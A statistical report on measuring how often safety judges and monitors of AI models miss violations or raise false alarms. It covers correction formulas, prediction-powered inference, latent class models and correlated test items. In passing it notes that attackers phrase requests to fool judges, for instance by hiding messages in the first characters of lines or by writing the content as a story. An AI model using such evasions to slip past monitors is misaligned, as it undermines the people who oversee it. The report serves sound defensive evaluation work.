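At a miss rate of 19%, the misses and false alarms cancel out, so the reported 5% is correct. The correction becomes more sensitive as the miss rate rises, because the denominator shrinks. If the judge flags acceptable responses at the same rate as violations, the denominator is zero and the reported rate contains no information about the true one.

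When violations are rare, errors in the false-alarm rate f affect the corrected violation rate more than errors in the miss rate m. The effect of a small error is proportional to 1 − θ for f and to θ for m, where θ is the true violation rate. If θ is 1%, an error of one percentage point in f has 99 times the effect of the same error in m.

Suppose a monitor flagged 0.5% of an agent's commands and had the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage monitor: 0.4% for false alarms (interval 0.3% to 0.5%) and 17% for misses (9% to 30%). The corrected violation rate rises only from 0.11% to 0.14% across the miss rate's interval, but falls from 0.24% to zero across the false-alarm rate's much narrower interval.

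Reviewing the flags avoids this problem because the reviewers remove the false alarms directly. Only the miss rate, m, still has to be estimated separately. The true rate is then the rate of confirmed violations divided by 1 − m. In the transcript example, this is 0.4%/0.67, or 0.6%.

### Using a distribution of miss rates

The correction needs one miss rate, but a beta-binomial fit gives a distribution. Which part of the fit to use depends on where the reported rate came from. The eight judge configurations from earlier, which missed 40 of 400 violations between them, give three different answers for a reported rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

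| Source of the reported 5% | Miss rate to use | Average corrected rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The configuration that missed 20 of 50 | Its own estimate, 37.5% | 6.6% | 5.4% to 8.2% |
| A new configuration | The fitted beta distribution | 4.6% | 4.0% to 7.5% |
| Many configurations with equal traffic | The mean rate, 10% | 4.5% | 4.1% to 5.0% |

For the new configuration, the true rate has about an 18% chance of being above the reported 5%. Using the single value of 10% would leave out this possibility. It would also slightly underestimate the average corrected rate, because high miss rates raise the corrected rate by more than low ones reduce it.

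The mean rate is correct when many configurations each handle the same amount of similar traffic, because the average reported rate then depends only on the average miss rate and the average false-alarm rate.

These ranges treat everything except the miss rate as known. A fuller calculation uses simulation:

1. Draw μ and s, then a miss rate, as in a full Bayesian analysis.
2. Draw a false-alarm rate from its own distribution, and a reported rate that allows for the number of items judged.
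3. Calculate the corrected rate, and repeat several thousand times.

The interval is the middle 95% of the results. If misses tend to rise as false alarms fall, the draws in steps 1 and 2 should reflect that. Both changes raise the corrected rate, so drawing the two rates independently would make the interval too narrow.

Some draws may give a negative violation rate because the drawn false-alarm rate is higher than the reported rate. Cutting these off at zero hides a conflict between the test data and the reported rate. Estimating all the rates together is better because the reported rate then also limits how high the false-alarm rate can be.

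### Testing whether a model is safe enough

Developers may only need to know whether the violation rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. It uses a small calibration set, which has both human labels and a judge's verdicts, and a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts. The calibration set gives estimates of m and f. The test then converts the limit α on the true rate into a limit on the reported rate:

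α′ = f + (1 − m − f)α

To pass, a model's reported rate must be below α′ by a margin. For a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model at the limit, the margin is

1.645 · √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀]

Here n is the number of items with only a judge's verdict, and the calibration set contains n₁ violations and n₀ acceptable items.

For example, if a judge misses two of 20 violations and flags eight of 80 acceptable responses in a calibration set, both error rates are 10%. With a limit of 25% on the violation rate and 10,000 further verdicts, α′ is 30% and the margin is 5 points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 25% of its responses, which corresponds to a corrected violation rate of 18.7%. A test using only the 100 human labels would require a rate below 17.9%, so the 10,000 verdicts make the test only slightly less strict. About two-thirds of the variance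 behind the margin comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, and only 2% comes from sampling error in the 10,000 verdicts.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps, which is hard to meet when violations are rare. If the limit on the violation rate is 5%, the true rate is 2% and the judge misses 10% of violations, its false-alarm rate must be below about 0.5%. Otherwise, the developer would do better to use the human labels alone.

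They tried the test on three public data sets. In two of them, on toxic comments and hate speech, the judge checks whether a small language model classified a comment correctly. In the third, SafeRLHF, the judge decides whether a language model's responses are unsafe, which is closer to a safety judge's work. In 1,000 trials per setting, the test kept wrong passes to about 5%. When the judge was good, the test passed more of the models that deserved to pass than a test using human labels alone.

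Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract that this error control holds in finite samples, but their theorem includes an extra error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for very small calibration sets or rare failures. They also show four calibration sets of 25 comments each, chosen to illustrate what can go wrong. With the same judge and task, the estimated false-alarm rates were 0%, 8%, 16% and 53%.

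With the 53% estimate, the test wrongly passed a classifier whose true error rate was 41%, above the 30% limit. The judge had reported errors in 44.7% of cases. Putting these numbers into the correction formula gives an impossible error rate of −17%, so a developer who calculated the corrected rate as well as the test result would have noticed the problem.

### Prediction-powered inference

The test of Feng and colleagues uses the human labels only to measure the judge. But a random sample of human labels also contains direct evidence about the violation rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that evidence and uses the judge to adjust it:

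θ = (human rate) + λ · (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the calibration set)

The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, so it gives little weight to a judge whose verdicts correlate weakly with the human labels.

In the calibration set of 100 responses, people found 20 violations and the judge flagged 26 responses. Suppose it flags 23% of the large set. The calibration set then seems to contain slightly more violations than usual, and the adjustment lowers the estimate:

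| Method | Estimated violation rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 23.0% | 0.4 |
| Human labels only | 20.0% | 4.0 |
| Correction formula | 16.3% | 3.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 17.0% | 3.1 |
| PPI++, λ ≈ 0.66 | 18.0% | 2.7 |

The uncorrected rate has a tiny standard error because the large set has 10,000 items, but the standard error does not account for the judge's mistakes. PPI++ is about as precise as 210 human labels would be without a judge. The correction formula barely improves on using the 100 labels alone, because it ignores the share of violations among them.

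Feng and colleagues found the same ordering in their experiments. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power than theirs, especially with poor judges. They accept the lower power because their method shows how good the judge is and which of its errors causes the problem. A developer can get both the power and this information about the judge by reporting m and f alongside a PPI++ estimate.

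### Constrained maximum likelihood

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the violation rate θ, the judge's miss rate m and its false alarm rate f together. Each item in the calibration set is a catch with probability θ(1 − m), a miss with probability θm, a false alarm with probability (1 − θ)f or a correct pass with probability (1 − θ)(1 − f). An item with only a judge's verdict is flagged with probability f + θ(1 − m − f). Maximum likelihood finds the values of θ, m and f that make all the observed counts most probable.

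Without further constraints, this gives 18.0% in the example, the same as PPI++. The reasoning from the transcript example explains why. In the calibration set, 18 of the 26 flagged responses and 2 of the 74 unflagged ones were violations, and applying these shares to the flagged and unflagged parts of the large set gives 18.0%.

Shen and colleagues add limits on m and f. They update a flat prior with the calibration counts to get a beta distribution for each error rate, then allow only values in the middle 75% of that distribution. For two misses in 20 violations, the miss rate must lie between about 6% and 22%. The limits narrow as the calibration set grows. They don't change the result in the example, because the unconstrained estimates of m and f already lie within them.

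These beta distributions describe uncertainty about one judge, and the method uses no data from other judges. If similar judge configurations are exchangeable, a beta-binomial fit to them could supply the limits instead. That would also avoid using the same human labels both to set the limits and in the likelihood, a weakness that Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Their theory does not cover this double use.

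On the toxic-comment data and SafeRLHF, the constrained method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, which makes the typical error up to about 5% smaller. A second version groups the items by the judge's confidence and estimates the rates separately in each group. Its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best competing method, which makes the typical error up to about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. On the toxic-comment data, they were smaller when the researchers spread human labels evenly over the groups instead of concentrating them where the judge was unsure.

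The method did badly in simulations with rare violations. With a true violation rate of 1%, a judge whose miss and false-alarm rates were both 1%, and 100 human labels, the estimates averaged 1.8% and had a root-mean-square error of nearly 8 percentage points. The human labels alone would have an error of 1 point, as would the judge's uncorrected rate. The average was close to the truth despite the large error, which suggests that a few of the 1,000 runs were very far off. Safety violations are often rarer than 1%, so the gains on SafeRLHF may not carry over.

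### What the calibration set must contain

Both papers assume that the calibration set is a random sample from the same population as the large set, that the judge's verdicts on different items are independent, and that the human labels are correct. Their experiments satisfy the sampling assumption because the researchers drew both sets at random from one collection.

A calibration set made up only of flagged items breaks all of these methods. The 500 flagged transcripts include 400 violations and 100 acceptable transcripts, all of them flagged, so the apparent miss rate is 0% and the apparent false-alarm rate is 100%. With those rates, the correction formula divides by zero. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 gives a violation rate of −19.5%.

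Developers may also add extra violations to a calibration set, since a random sample would contain few. Suppose half of the 100 responses in the earlier example were violations and the judge still had error rates of 10%. The correction formula would again give 16.3%, because it uses only the error rates from the calibration set. PPI++ and unconstrained maximum likelihood would both give about 29%, because they treat the calibration set's 50% violation rate as evidence about ordinary traffic. Both methods would need to weight each item based on its known chance of selection.

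The correction formula has a weaker but still strict requirement. The violations in the calibration set must be as hard for the judge to spot as those in the large set, and the acceptable items must be as likely to cause false alarms. Extra violations taken from an old benchmark or written for calibration may not meet this requirement. Violations that reviewers find by sampling unflagged traffic do come from the right population, so they are worth keeping for later calibration, along with their selection probabilities.

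## Can repeated verdicts reveal a judge's error rate without human labels?

Every correction in the previous section needs people to label some items. Verdicts are much cheaper, because an operator pays only for the computing to run one judge ten times on the same item, or to run ten different judges on it. When two verdicts on an item disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the pattern of agreement gives some information about error rates.

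Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to use that information for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. Their model is a latent class model, which means that it treats the truth about each item as a hidden category. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe it in general form. With only two categories, the probability of a particular set of verdicts on one item is

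P(verdicts) = θ · ∏ P(verdict of judge j | violation) + (1 − θ) · ∏ P(verdict of judge j | acceptable)

Here θ is the violation rate, and ∏ is the product over the judges. Taking the product assumes that judges err independently once we know whether the item is a violation.

Under that assumption, three judges are enough. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give formulas that recover the error rates directly. Write J for a judge's flag rate on violations minus its flag rate on acceptable items, so J = 1 − m − f, where m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The covariance of two judges' verdicts is the share of items that both flag, minus the share that both would flag if their verdicts were unrelated. It equals

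c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂

A similar quantity for all three judges, the average product of their deviations from their own flag rates, is

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃

Suppose three judges flag 26%, 24% and 20% of the same responses. Their covariances are 0.0896, 0.064 and 0.056, and T is 0.0269. The error rates then follow in three steps:

- T²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) is 2.25. According to the formulas it must also equal (1 − 2θ)²/[θ(1 − θ)], so θ is 20% or 80%. T is positive, which rules out 80%.
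- With θ known, the covariances give J values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5.
- Each judge flags a share f + θJ of all responses, so every false-alarm rate is 10%, and the miss rates are 10%, 20% and 40%.

Nobody labelled any of the responses. Two judges would not have been enough, because they would have provided only three numbers (two flag rates and one covariance) to estimate five unknowns.

With more judges, a computer fits the model by maximum likelihood. Dawid and Skene's EM algorithm starts with a guess about which items are violations and estimates each judge's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is a violation, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Pullin and colleagues note that the estimates often end up at exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely plausible. Their Bayesian version avoids this with a prior equivalent to about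 eight imaginary verdicts per judge and category, 60% of them correct.

The same model can be used when one judge gives several verdicts on each item. Pullin and colleagues describe a version in which all raters have the same error rates, so it doesn't matter which rater gave which verdict.

### What ten verdicts from one judge are worth

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tests whether repeated verdicts from a language model are independent. The judge had to decide whether each of 250 answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. At least two people had labelled every answer, and a third had settled their disagreements. Wrong answers stand in for violations here, so accepting one (a "false acceptance" in the paper) is a miss, and rejecting a right answer is a false alarm.

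Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. One prompt came from the benchmark's developers, one also asked the judge to rate the item's difficulty, and one left out the reference answer. About half of the answers were wrong in the balanced split of 150 items, and 76% were wrong in the hard split of 100 items.

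The verdicts were far from independent. Among items with the same true label, the intraclass correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on the balanced split. Dividing the number of verdicts per item, N, by the design effect gives the effective number of independent verdicts:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] = 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Ten verdicts on the same violation gave about as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. An operator who had such a judge assess 100 violations ten times each would learn about as much about its miss rate as by having it assess 107 to 181 violations once each. Treating the ten verdicts as independent would make the standard error about 2.7 times too small in a typical setting.

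More verdicts on the same item hardly help, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. In the second form of the formula, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero as N grows, but ρ stays the same. Repetition averages out the randomness in a judge's verdicts on an item, but it does not change whether the judge tends to get that item wrong. The table gives values for four of the judges with the benchmark's own prompt. The last two columns are extrapolations.

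| Judge | ρ | N_eff, 5 verdicts | N_eff, 10 verdicts | N_eff, 20 verdicts | Limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.80 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

The correlation had no clear relation to a model's size. The judges' own difficulty ratings also explained little of it, partly because the judges rated nearly every item as easy.

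### Consistent mistakes look like correct verdicts

Suppose a judge reads 50 violations and 50 acceptable items ten times each and gives each item the same verdict every time. It flags 35 of the violations and five of the acceptable items. Its miss rate is 30% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, but the data consist of 40 items with ten flags and 60 with none. Fitting a latent class model with independent verdicts would give an error rate of zero and a violation rate of 40%, because random errors would have produced many mixed counts.

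Zhang and Martinez found this error throughout their data. They fitted the independent version, a mixture of two binomial distributions, in 42 settings (seven judges, three prompts and two splits). The model never produced a 95% interval for the miss rate that contained the value calculated from human labels. It also underestimated the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate in all 42 settings, typically by 31 percentage points.

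Their alternative replaces each binomial with a beta-binomial. In this report's terms, the number of flags k that an item receives in N verdicts follows

k ~ θ · BetaBin(N, (1 − m)s, ms) + (1 − θ) · BetaBin(N, fs, (1 − f)s), with s = (1 − ρ)/ρ

The beta distribution here describes items, whereas in earlier sections it described judges. Each fit covers one judge, and each item has its own probability of being flagged. These probabilities average 1 − m for violations and f for acceptable items. A high ρ means that the judge reliably flags some violations and almost always misses others. It does not measure how much judges differ from one another.

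The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the values calculated from human labels.

| Model and split | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Average width of the miss-rate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, balanced | 0% | 24% | 4 points |
| Binomial, hard | 0% | 0% | 6 points |
| Beta-binomial, balanced | 90% | 100% | 53 points |
| Beta-binomial, hard | 57% | 67% | 38 points |

The beta-binomial intervals reflect the uncertainty far better, but they are too wide to be very useful. An interval 53 points wide could run from 5% to 58%. Zhang and Martinez's priors alone imply an interval for the miss rate from about 0.4% to 78%, so ten verdicts on each of 150 items narrowed the interval by only about a third on average. The 42 settings also share the same items and judges, so they are not 42 separate tests of the method.

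### When the verdicts have only one explanation

A model is identifiable if no two sets of parameter values produce the same distribution of data. For the binomial version, three verdicts per item are enough if the judge is better than chance. The beta-binomial version has an additional parameter, ρ. Zhang and Martinez prove that it needs at least four verdicts per item, and that five are enough for almost all parameter values.

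Four verdicts can fail because they give only four independent numbers for four unknowns, and the equations can have two solutions. Zhang and Martinez found a pair of explanations that produce exactly the same counts:

| | Violation rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Second explanation | 75% | 38% | 5% | 0.71 |

With a fifth verdict, the two would produce different distributions.

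The judge must be better than chance, meaning that it flags violations more often than acceptable items, so J is positive. Without labels, the data don't show which hidden category contains the violations. A judge that misses 20% of violations and flags 10% of acceptable items when 30% of items are violations would produce the same counts as one that misses 90% and flags 80% when 70% are violations. The analyst has to rule out the second case by assumption.

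Some safety judges break this assumption. In the test on Chinese responses to disguised requests, PolyGuard missed 57% of violations and flagged 69% of acceptable responses. Given repeated verdicts with those rates, the model's estimates would move towards a miss rate of 31%, a false-alarm rate of 43% and a violation rate of 80%, although only about 20% of the responses were violations. In Zhang and Martinez's study, J was zero or negative in seven settings on the hard split, all without the reference answer. In all seven, the intervals for both error rates excluded the true values, which explains most of the poor coverage on that split.

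A judge that is barely better than chance is almost as hard to assess. When J was below 0.2, the estimated share of correct answers was off by 34 points on average. The error fell to 12 points for J between 0.2 and 0.5, and to 3 points for J above 0.8. In the Chinese test, only YuFeng-XGuard had a J above 0.5.

High correlation causes problems even with enough verdicts and a good judge. Zhang and Martinez simulated 250 items with ten verdicts each, a miss rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. They fitted both models by maximum likelihood.

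| ρ | Average estimate of the sum, binomial | Average estimate of the sum, beta-binomial | Coverage of the beta-binomial interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | 24.8% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 22.9% | 25.4% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 16.3% | 23.4% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 8.2% | 15.0% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 36% |

Twenty verdicts per item gave nearly the same results as ten. As ρ approaches 1, all the verdicts on an item become identical and the data reduce to one number, the share of items flagged, as in the example with 40 flagged items. That number alone cannot determine a violation rate and two error rates.

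The real judges had a typical ρ of about 0.75 on the balanced split. At that ρ, the simulated intervals covered the truth only 56% of the time. The benchmark intervals reached 90% coverage, but they were Bayesian, and the priors helped keep them wide. An operator who takes a single best estimate from such a fit should still expect it to be too low.

### What a few labels add

Zhang and Martinez also supplied the model with the true labels of 10% of the items. The average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points in the settings with J above zero, and from 27.3 to 4.0 points in the other seven. With labels, it is no longer necessary to assume that the judge is better than chance, and two verdicts per item are enough to identify the model.

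In three settings with J near 0.16, labelling 5% of the items (five to seven answers) reduced the error from 28.6 to 3.0 points. This result is too good to expect in practice, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items so that the proportions of right and wrong answers nearly matched those in the whole sample. A reviewer who doesn't yet know the labels cannot do that. A random sample of five answers from the hard split would have a 24.5% chance of containing no correct answers.

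The labels did not help identify which individual answers were wrong, since labels on other items can't supply evidence missing from an item's own verdicts. Zhang and Martinez measured this by the probability that the model ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 50% is chance. In the settings with J near 0.16, this probability fell from 65% without labels to 52% with 5% labelled. In six of 15 fits, the model ranked the answers backwards because the few labels had misled it.

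A second simulation used labels for 50 of 500 items, chosen at random, with ρ at 0.5. For a good judge (J = 0.75), combining the labels with the repeated verdicts estimated the share of correct answers with a typical error of 3.7 points, compared with 6.8 for the labels alone and 4.8 for the original form of prediction-powered inference. For a weak judge (J = 0.20), the typical error was 6.4 points for the combination and 6.5 for the labels alone, so ten verdicts on each of the 500 items added almost nothing to the 50 labels.

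### Different judges make the same mistakes

Using one verdict from each of several judges, instead of ten from one judge, should reduce the correlation. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by having nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer for each item was the majority verdict of 100 people.

On the main data set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine verdicts were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models would raise that to at most about 2.6. Most of Zhang and Martinez's repeated verdicts did worse, although the tasks differ. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, but a latent class model would treat nearly all of these unanimous answers as correct. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting, which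 recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

Ameur and colleagues measured how dependence between judges affects estimates, though in simulations of AI agents' success rates. As the dependence between three judges grew, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. When humans labeled a random 10% of the agents' runs, the error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points. The researchers recommend random human review by default and would use a panel of judges only to check how sensitive the result is to assumptions.

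Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that unless we restrict how the judges' errors can depend on each other, their verdicts are compatible with every violation rate from 0 to 100%. This is because violations and acceptable items could produce the same distribution of verdicts, in which case the verdicts contain no information about which items are violations. An interval method that guaranteed 95% coverage under every kind of dependence would have to return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

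Zhang and Martinez's model avoids this result by replacing independence with an assumed shape for the dependence. It assumes that flag probabilities follow one beta distribution for violations and another for acceptable items, with the same ρ. Without labels, an analyst can check only whether the two distributions together fit the counts. A different pair of distributions might fit equally well and imply a different miss rate.

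Outside information about error rates narrows the range. If a judge flags a share r of items, misses at most a share m of violations and raises false alarms on at most a share f of acceptable items, Chen and colleagues show that the violation rate must satisfy

(r − f)/(1 − f) ≤ θ ≤ r/(1 − m)

If a judge flags 5% of responses, with a miss rate of at most 30% and a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the violation rate lies between 4.0% and 7.1%. These bounds hold without any assumption about dependence, but the limits on the miss and false-alarm rates have to come from labelled data.

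### Human labels can be wrong too

Using human labels as the truth causes errors of its own, especially when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are violations, and people mislabel 5% of the violations and 5% of the acceptable items. They label 95 real violations and 45 acceptable items as violations, 140 in all. A perfect judge would pass those 45 acceptable items, so it would seem to miss 45 of 140 violations, or 32%.

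Ilia and Aziz allow for this in their model of automated judges of factual answers. Each item has its own probability q of being a violation (in their case, a wrong answer), and human labels only make q more or less likely to be high. Written in this report's terms, the model is

q_i ~ Beta(0.5 + labels of "violation", 0.5 + labels of "acceptable")

P(judge j flags item i) = q_i(1 − m_j) + (1 − q_i)f_j

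One human label of "violation" gives q an average of 75%, and two give 83%. If two people disagree, the average is 50%. This suits items on which people reasonably differ, because q can stay between 0 and 1.

The data were 100 answers for each of 12 combinations of question set and answering model. One author labelled all the answers, and another relabelled those from two of the 12 combinations. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.88 for trivia questions and 0.75 for ambiguous ones. If right and wrong answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they agreed 94% of the time. A starting probability of 75% after one label therefore seems too cautious for the trivia questions.

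The judges' own verdicts also affect q, so shared mistakes are a problem here too. If several similar judges all pass a violation that one person labelled correctly, they can lower q and make their own miss rates look smaller. Ilia and Aziz's judges include text-overlap scores with different cut-offs, and judges that use the same score tend to agree.

The priors for the judges' error rates are flat and separate, so the model doesn't pull the estimate for a judge with few verdicts toward the other judges' rates. Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of Dawid and Skene's model that partially pools the raters' error rates, using normal distributions on a transformed scale instead of betas. Combining this pooling with uncertain labels and a correlation within items would cover all three sources of variation, but it would need much more data than a fit to one judge.

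(Ilia and Aziz divide their false-positive and false-negative rates by all items, as *SARSteer* does, so neither is comparable with the rates used here.)

### Correct answers and safe answers

Zhang and Martinez studied whether answers were correct, as did Ilia and Aziz. Neither pair tested a safety judge, and Zhang and Martinez do not claim that their correlations apply to other tasks or to proprietary models. There are several reasons to expect different results for safety.

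At least half of Zhang and Martinez's items were wrong answers, but violations are rare in ordinary use. Torrance (1994) warns that latent class methods for medical tests are most dangerous when the condition is rare and false positives are common. Suppose nine of 100,000 conversation turns are violations, and a judge reads each turn ten times and flags the same 1% of acceptable turns every time. About 1,000 acceptable turns then get ten flags each. A model that assumes the verdicts are independent would count those turns as violations, and its estimate of the miss rate would hardly depend on whether the judge caught the nine real ones.

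People who try to get harmful help from a model also choose wordings to fool the judge. If a wording works, it will probably work on all ten readings, which would make ρ higher for violations than for acceptable items. Zhang and Martinez's model uses the same ρ for both.

People can interpret a safety rule differently and so disagree about whether a response breaks it, while whether an answer matches a reference is usually a matter of fact. Agreement between the two safety experts mentioned earlier reached a kappa of only 0.69. If a judge's interpretation of the rule differs from the operator's, its verdicts may all agree with each other and still be wrong by the operator's standard.

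Many safety judges are classifiers that always give the same item the same score. Running such a judge ten times produces ten identical verdicts, so ρ is 1 and repetition adds no information. For judges whose verdicts do vary, an operator can measure ρ by running the judge repeatedly on a few dozen labelled violations, and those labels also give a direct estimate of the miss rate.

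## What goes wrong when test items resemble one another or are shared by all judges?

Ten verdicts on the same violation provide little more information than one. The same can be true of verdicts on ten different violations written from one template, because a judge is likely to catch or miss most of them together. Safety tests often contain such groups, since a test writer who finds one prompt that works tends to write variations on it.

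A second problem arises when several judges read the same items, as they do in most published comparisons. They may all miss a violation that is hard to recognise, so their results are not independent. Both problems can occur even when the test violations are typical of those in real use.

### Families of similar items

Suppose a test has 100 violations in ten families of ten. A judge misses every violation in two families and catches all the others, so its miss rate is 20%. If the 100 verdicts were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 13% to 29%. But the test effectively contains only ten separate items, of which the judge missed two. The exact 95% interval for two misses in ten is 2.5% to 56%.

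Verdicts within a family are not usually identical. The design effect covers the cases in between, if ρ now measures how alike one judge's verdicts are on two violations from the same family:

| ρ within a family | Design effect | Independent violations that the 100 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 9.6 | 10 |

Writing more variations barely helps when ρ is high. At 0.95, ten families of 100 are still worth only about ten independent violations.

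Families can also make judges with the same miss rate appear to differ. Suppose every judge configuration has a true miss rate of 20%, but each reads its own ten families of ten items and catches or misses each family as a whole. The number of misses then has a variance of 160, compared with 16 if verdicts were independent. A beta-binomial model with one group per configuration would attribute the excess variance to differences between configurations. It would estimate a concentration of 10, which implies that miss rates vary across configurations with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, even though the true rates are all the same.

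### A beta-binomial model with one group per family

Bowyer and colleagues use the beta-binomial model for a single AI model's answers, with a group for each cluster of questions. For a safety judge, x_t would be the number of misses among the n_t violations in family t:

μ ~ Beta(1, 1), s ~ Gamma(1, 1)

p_t ~ Beta(μs, (1 − μ)s), x_t ~ Binomial(n_t, p_t)

Here μ is the judge's average miss rate over families, and s measures how similar the families' miss rates are. To fit the model, a computer draws many pairs of μ and s from their priors, weights each pair by the beta-binomial probability of the observed counts, and resamples the pairs according to those weights. In the example with two missed families, this gives an interval for μ of roughly 5% to 49%.

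The usual correction, a clustered standard error, also allows for similarity between verdicts in the same family. For each pair of verdicts in a family, it multiplies their deviations from the average and adds the product to the variance. In the example, this raises the standard error from 4 to 12.6 percentage points, but the resulting interval, −5% to 45%, includes impossible negative rates. The correction is reliable only when there are many families, and the example has ten.

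Only this model's intervals had the right coverage in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. Even the Wilson interval, which is designed for small samples and had worked well with independent questions, failed when questions were clustered. When the researchers generated accuracies from other distributions, Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as standard ones. This partly answers the concern that the simulations favoured the model by using its own priors.

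The Gamma(1, 1) prior for s puts 95% of its probability on values below 3, which correspond to a ρ above 0.25. Using it means assuming that questions in a cluster are strongly alike. If a safety test's families are only loosely related, with a ρ of 0.1 for example, a prior that puts more probability on larger values of s would be more suitable.

### Finding the families

Test writers who use templates can record which template produced each item. Without such a record, the text of the items provides some evidence of which ones are related. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska et al., 2024) found that a model's results on different prompts are correlated, partly because the prompts have similar meanings. Allowing for this correlation changed the ranking of models on major benchmarks.

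*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to group prompts with similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, produced by a language model, that represents a prompt's meaning. All the prompts in a group share one success rate, which has a flat beta prior. The researchers estimate the number of groups along with these success rates.

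They tested the method on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models. Two small, older models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, answered each prompt 25 times. The number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the estimated number of groups. Grouping reduced the average error in predicting results for held-out prompts by 4% to 73%.

The figures of 1.3 to 5.6 count each group of prompts as one independent item, regardless of its size. As in the table above, a group provides only as much information as one item if its verdicts are almost perfectly correlated, so the real overstatement may be smaller.

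Similar meaning is also an imperfect guide to which violations a judge will miss together. In the test on disguised Chinese requests, most judges missed most of the violations that hid a message in the first characters of successive lines. Those violations could concern very different subjects, yet a judge would still tend to miss them together. Conversely, the HarmBench judge missed three times as many violations when the same content was written as a story instead of a bullet list.

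Weighting families equally also changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose one family has 55 violations and nine others have five each, and a judge misses 44 in the large family and none elsewhere. The judge's miss rate is 44% if every violation counts equally and 8% if every family does. Equal weights for families make sense when a family is large only because its template was easy to vary. But if the violations are a random sample of real traffic, a large family represents a common kind of violation, and 44% is the better estimate of the share of violations the judge misses in that traffic. A beta-binomial fit weights families more equally as ρ rises, regardless of which quantity the analyst wants to estimate.

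The choice of weighting changed the comparison between the two models in the Garak tests. In a set of attacks using terminal control codes, the plain averages were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. Giving equal weight to automatically found groups gave 26% and 24%. Using hand-labelled groups instead gave 20% and 23%, which reversed the order.

Llewellyn and colleagues' interval for Mamba on this test is 24% to 28%, much narrower than the conventional 22% to 40%, even though their method counts fewer independent items. It is narrower because they average the success rates of the groups in the test and do not treat those groups as a sample from a larger population. Their interval therefore describes performance only on these kinds of attack. An operator who wants to know about other kinds needs a model like Bowyer and colleagues', which draws each family's rate from a common distribution.

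### When every judge reads the same items

Suppose ten judges read the same 50 violations and all miss the same ten. Because the ten counts are identical, a beta-binomial model with one group per judge estimates no variation between judges and treats the data as 100 misses in 500 independent verdicts. Its interval for the miss rate is about 16% to 24%. But the ten judges provide no more information than one judge would, so the interval should be the one for ten misses in 50, which is about 11% to 33%.

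Mixing easy and hard violations is not a problem if each judge reads its own random sample, because each judge's count of misses is still binomial. But when all judges share one sample, an unusually hard set of violations raises every judge's miss rate at once, and the differences between judges do not reveal this.

The variance of the average miss rate has three parts when J judges each read the same I violations:

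Var(average) = V_J/J + V_I/I + V_R/(IJ)

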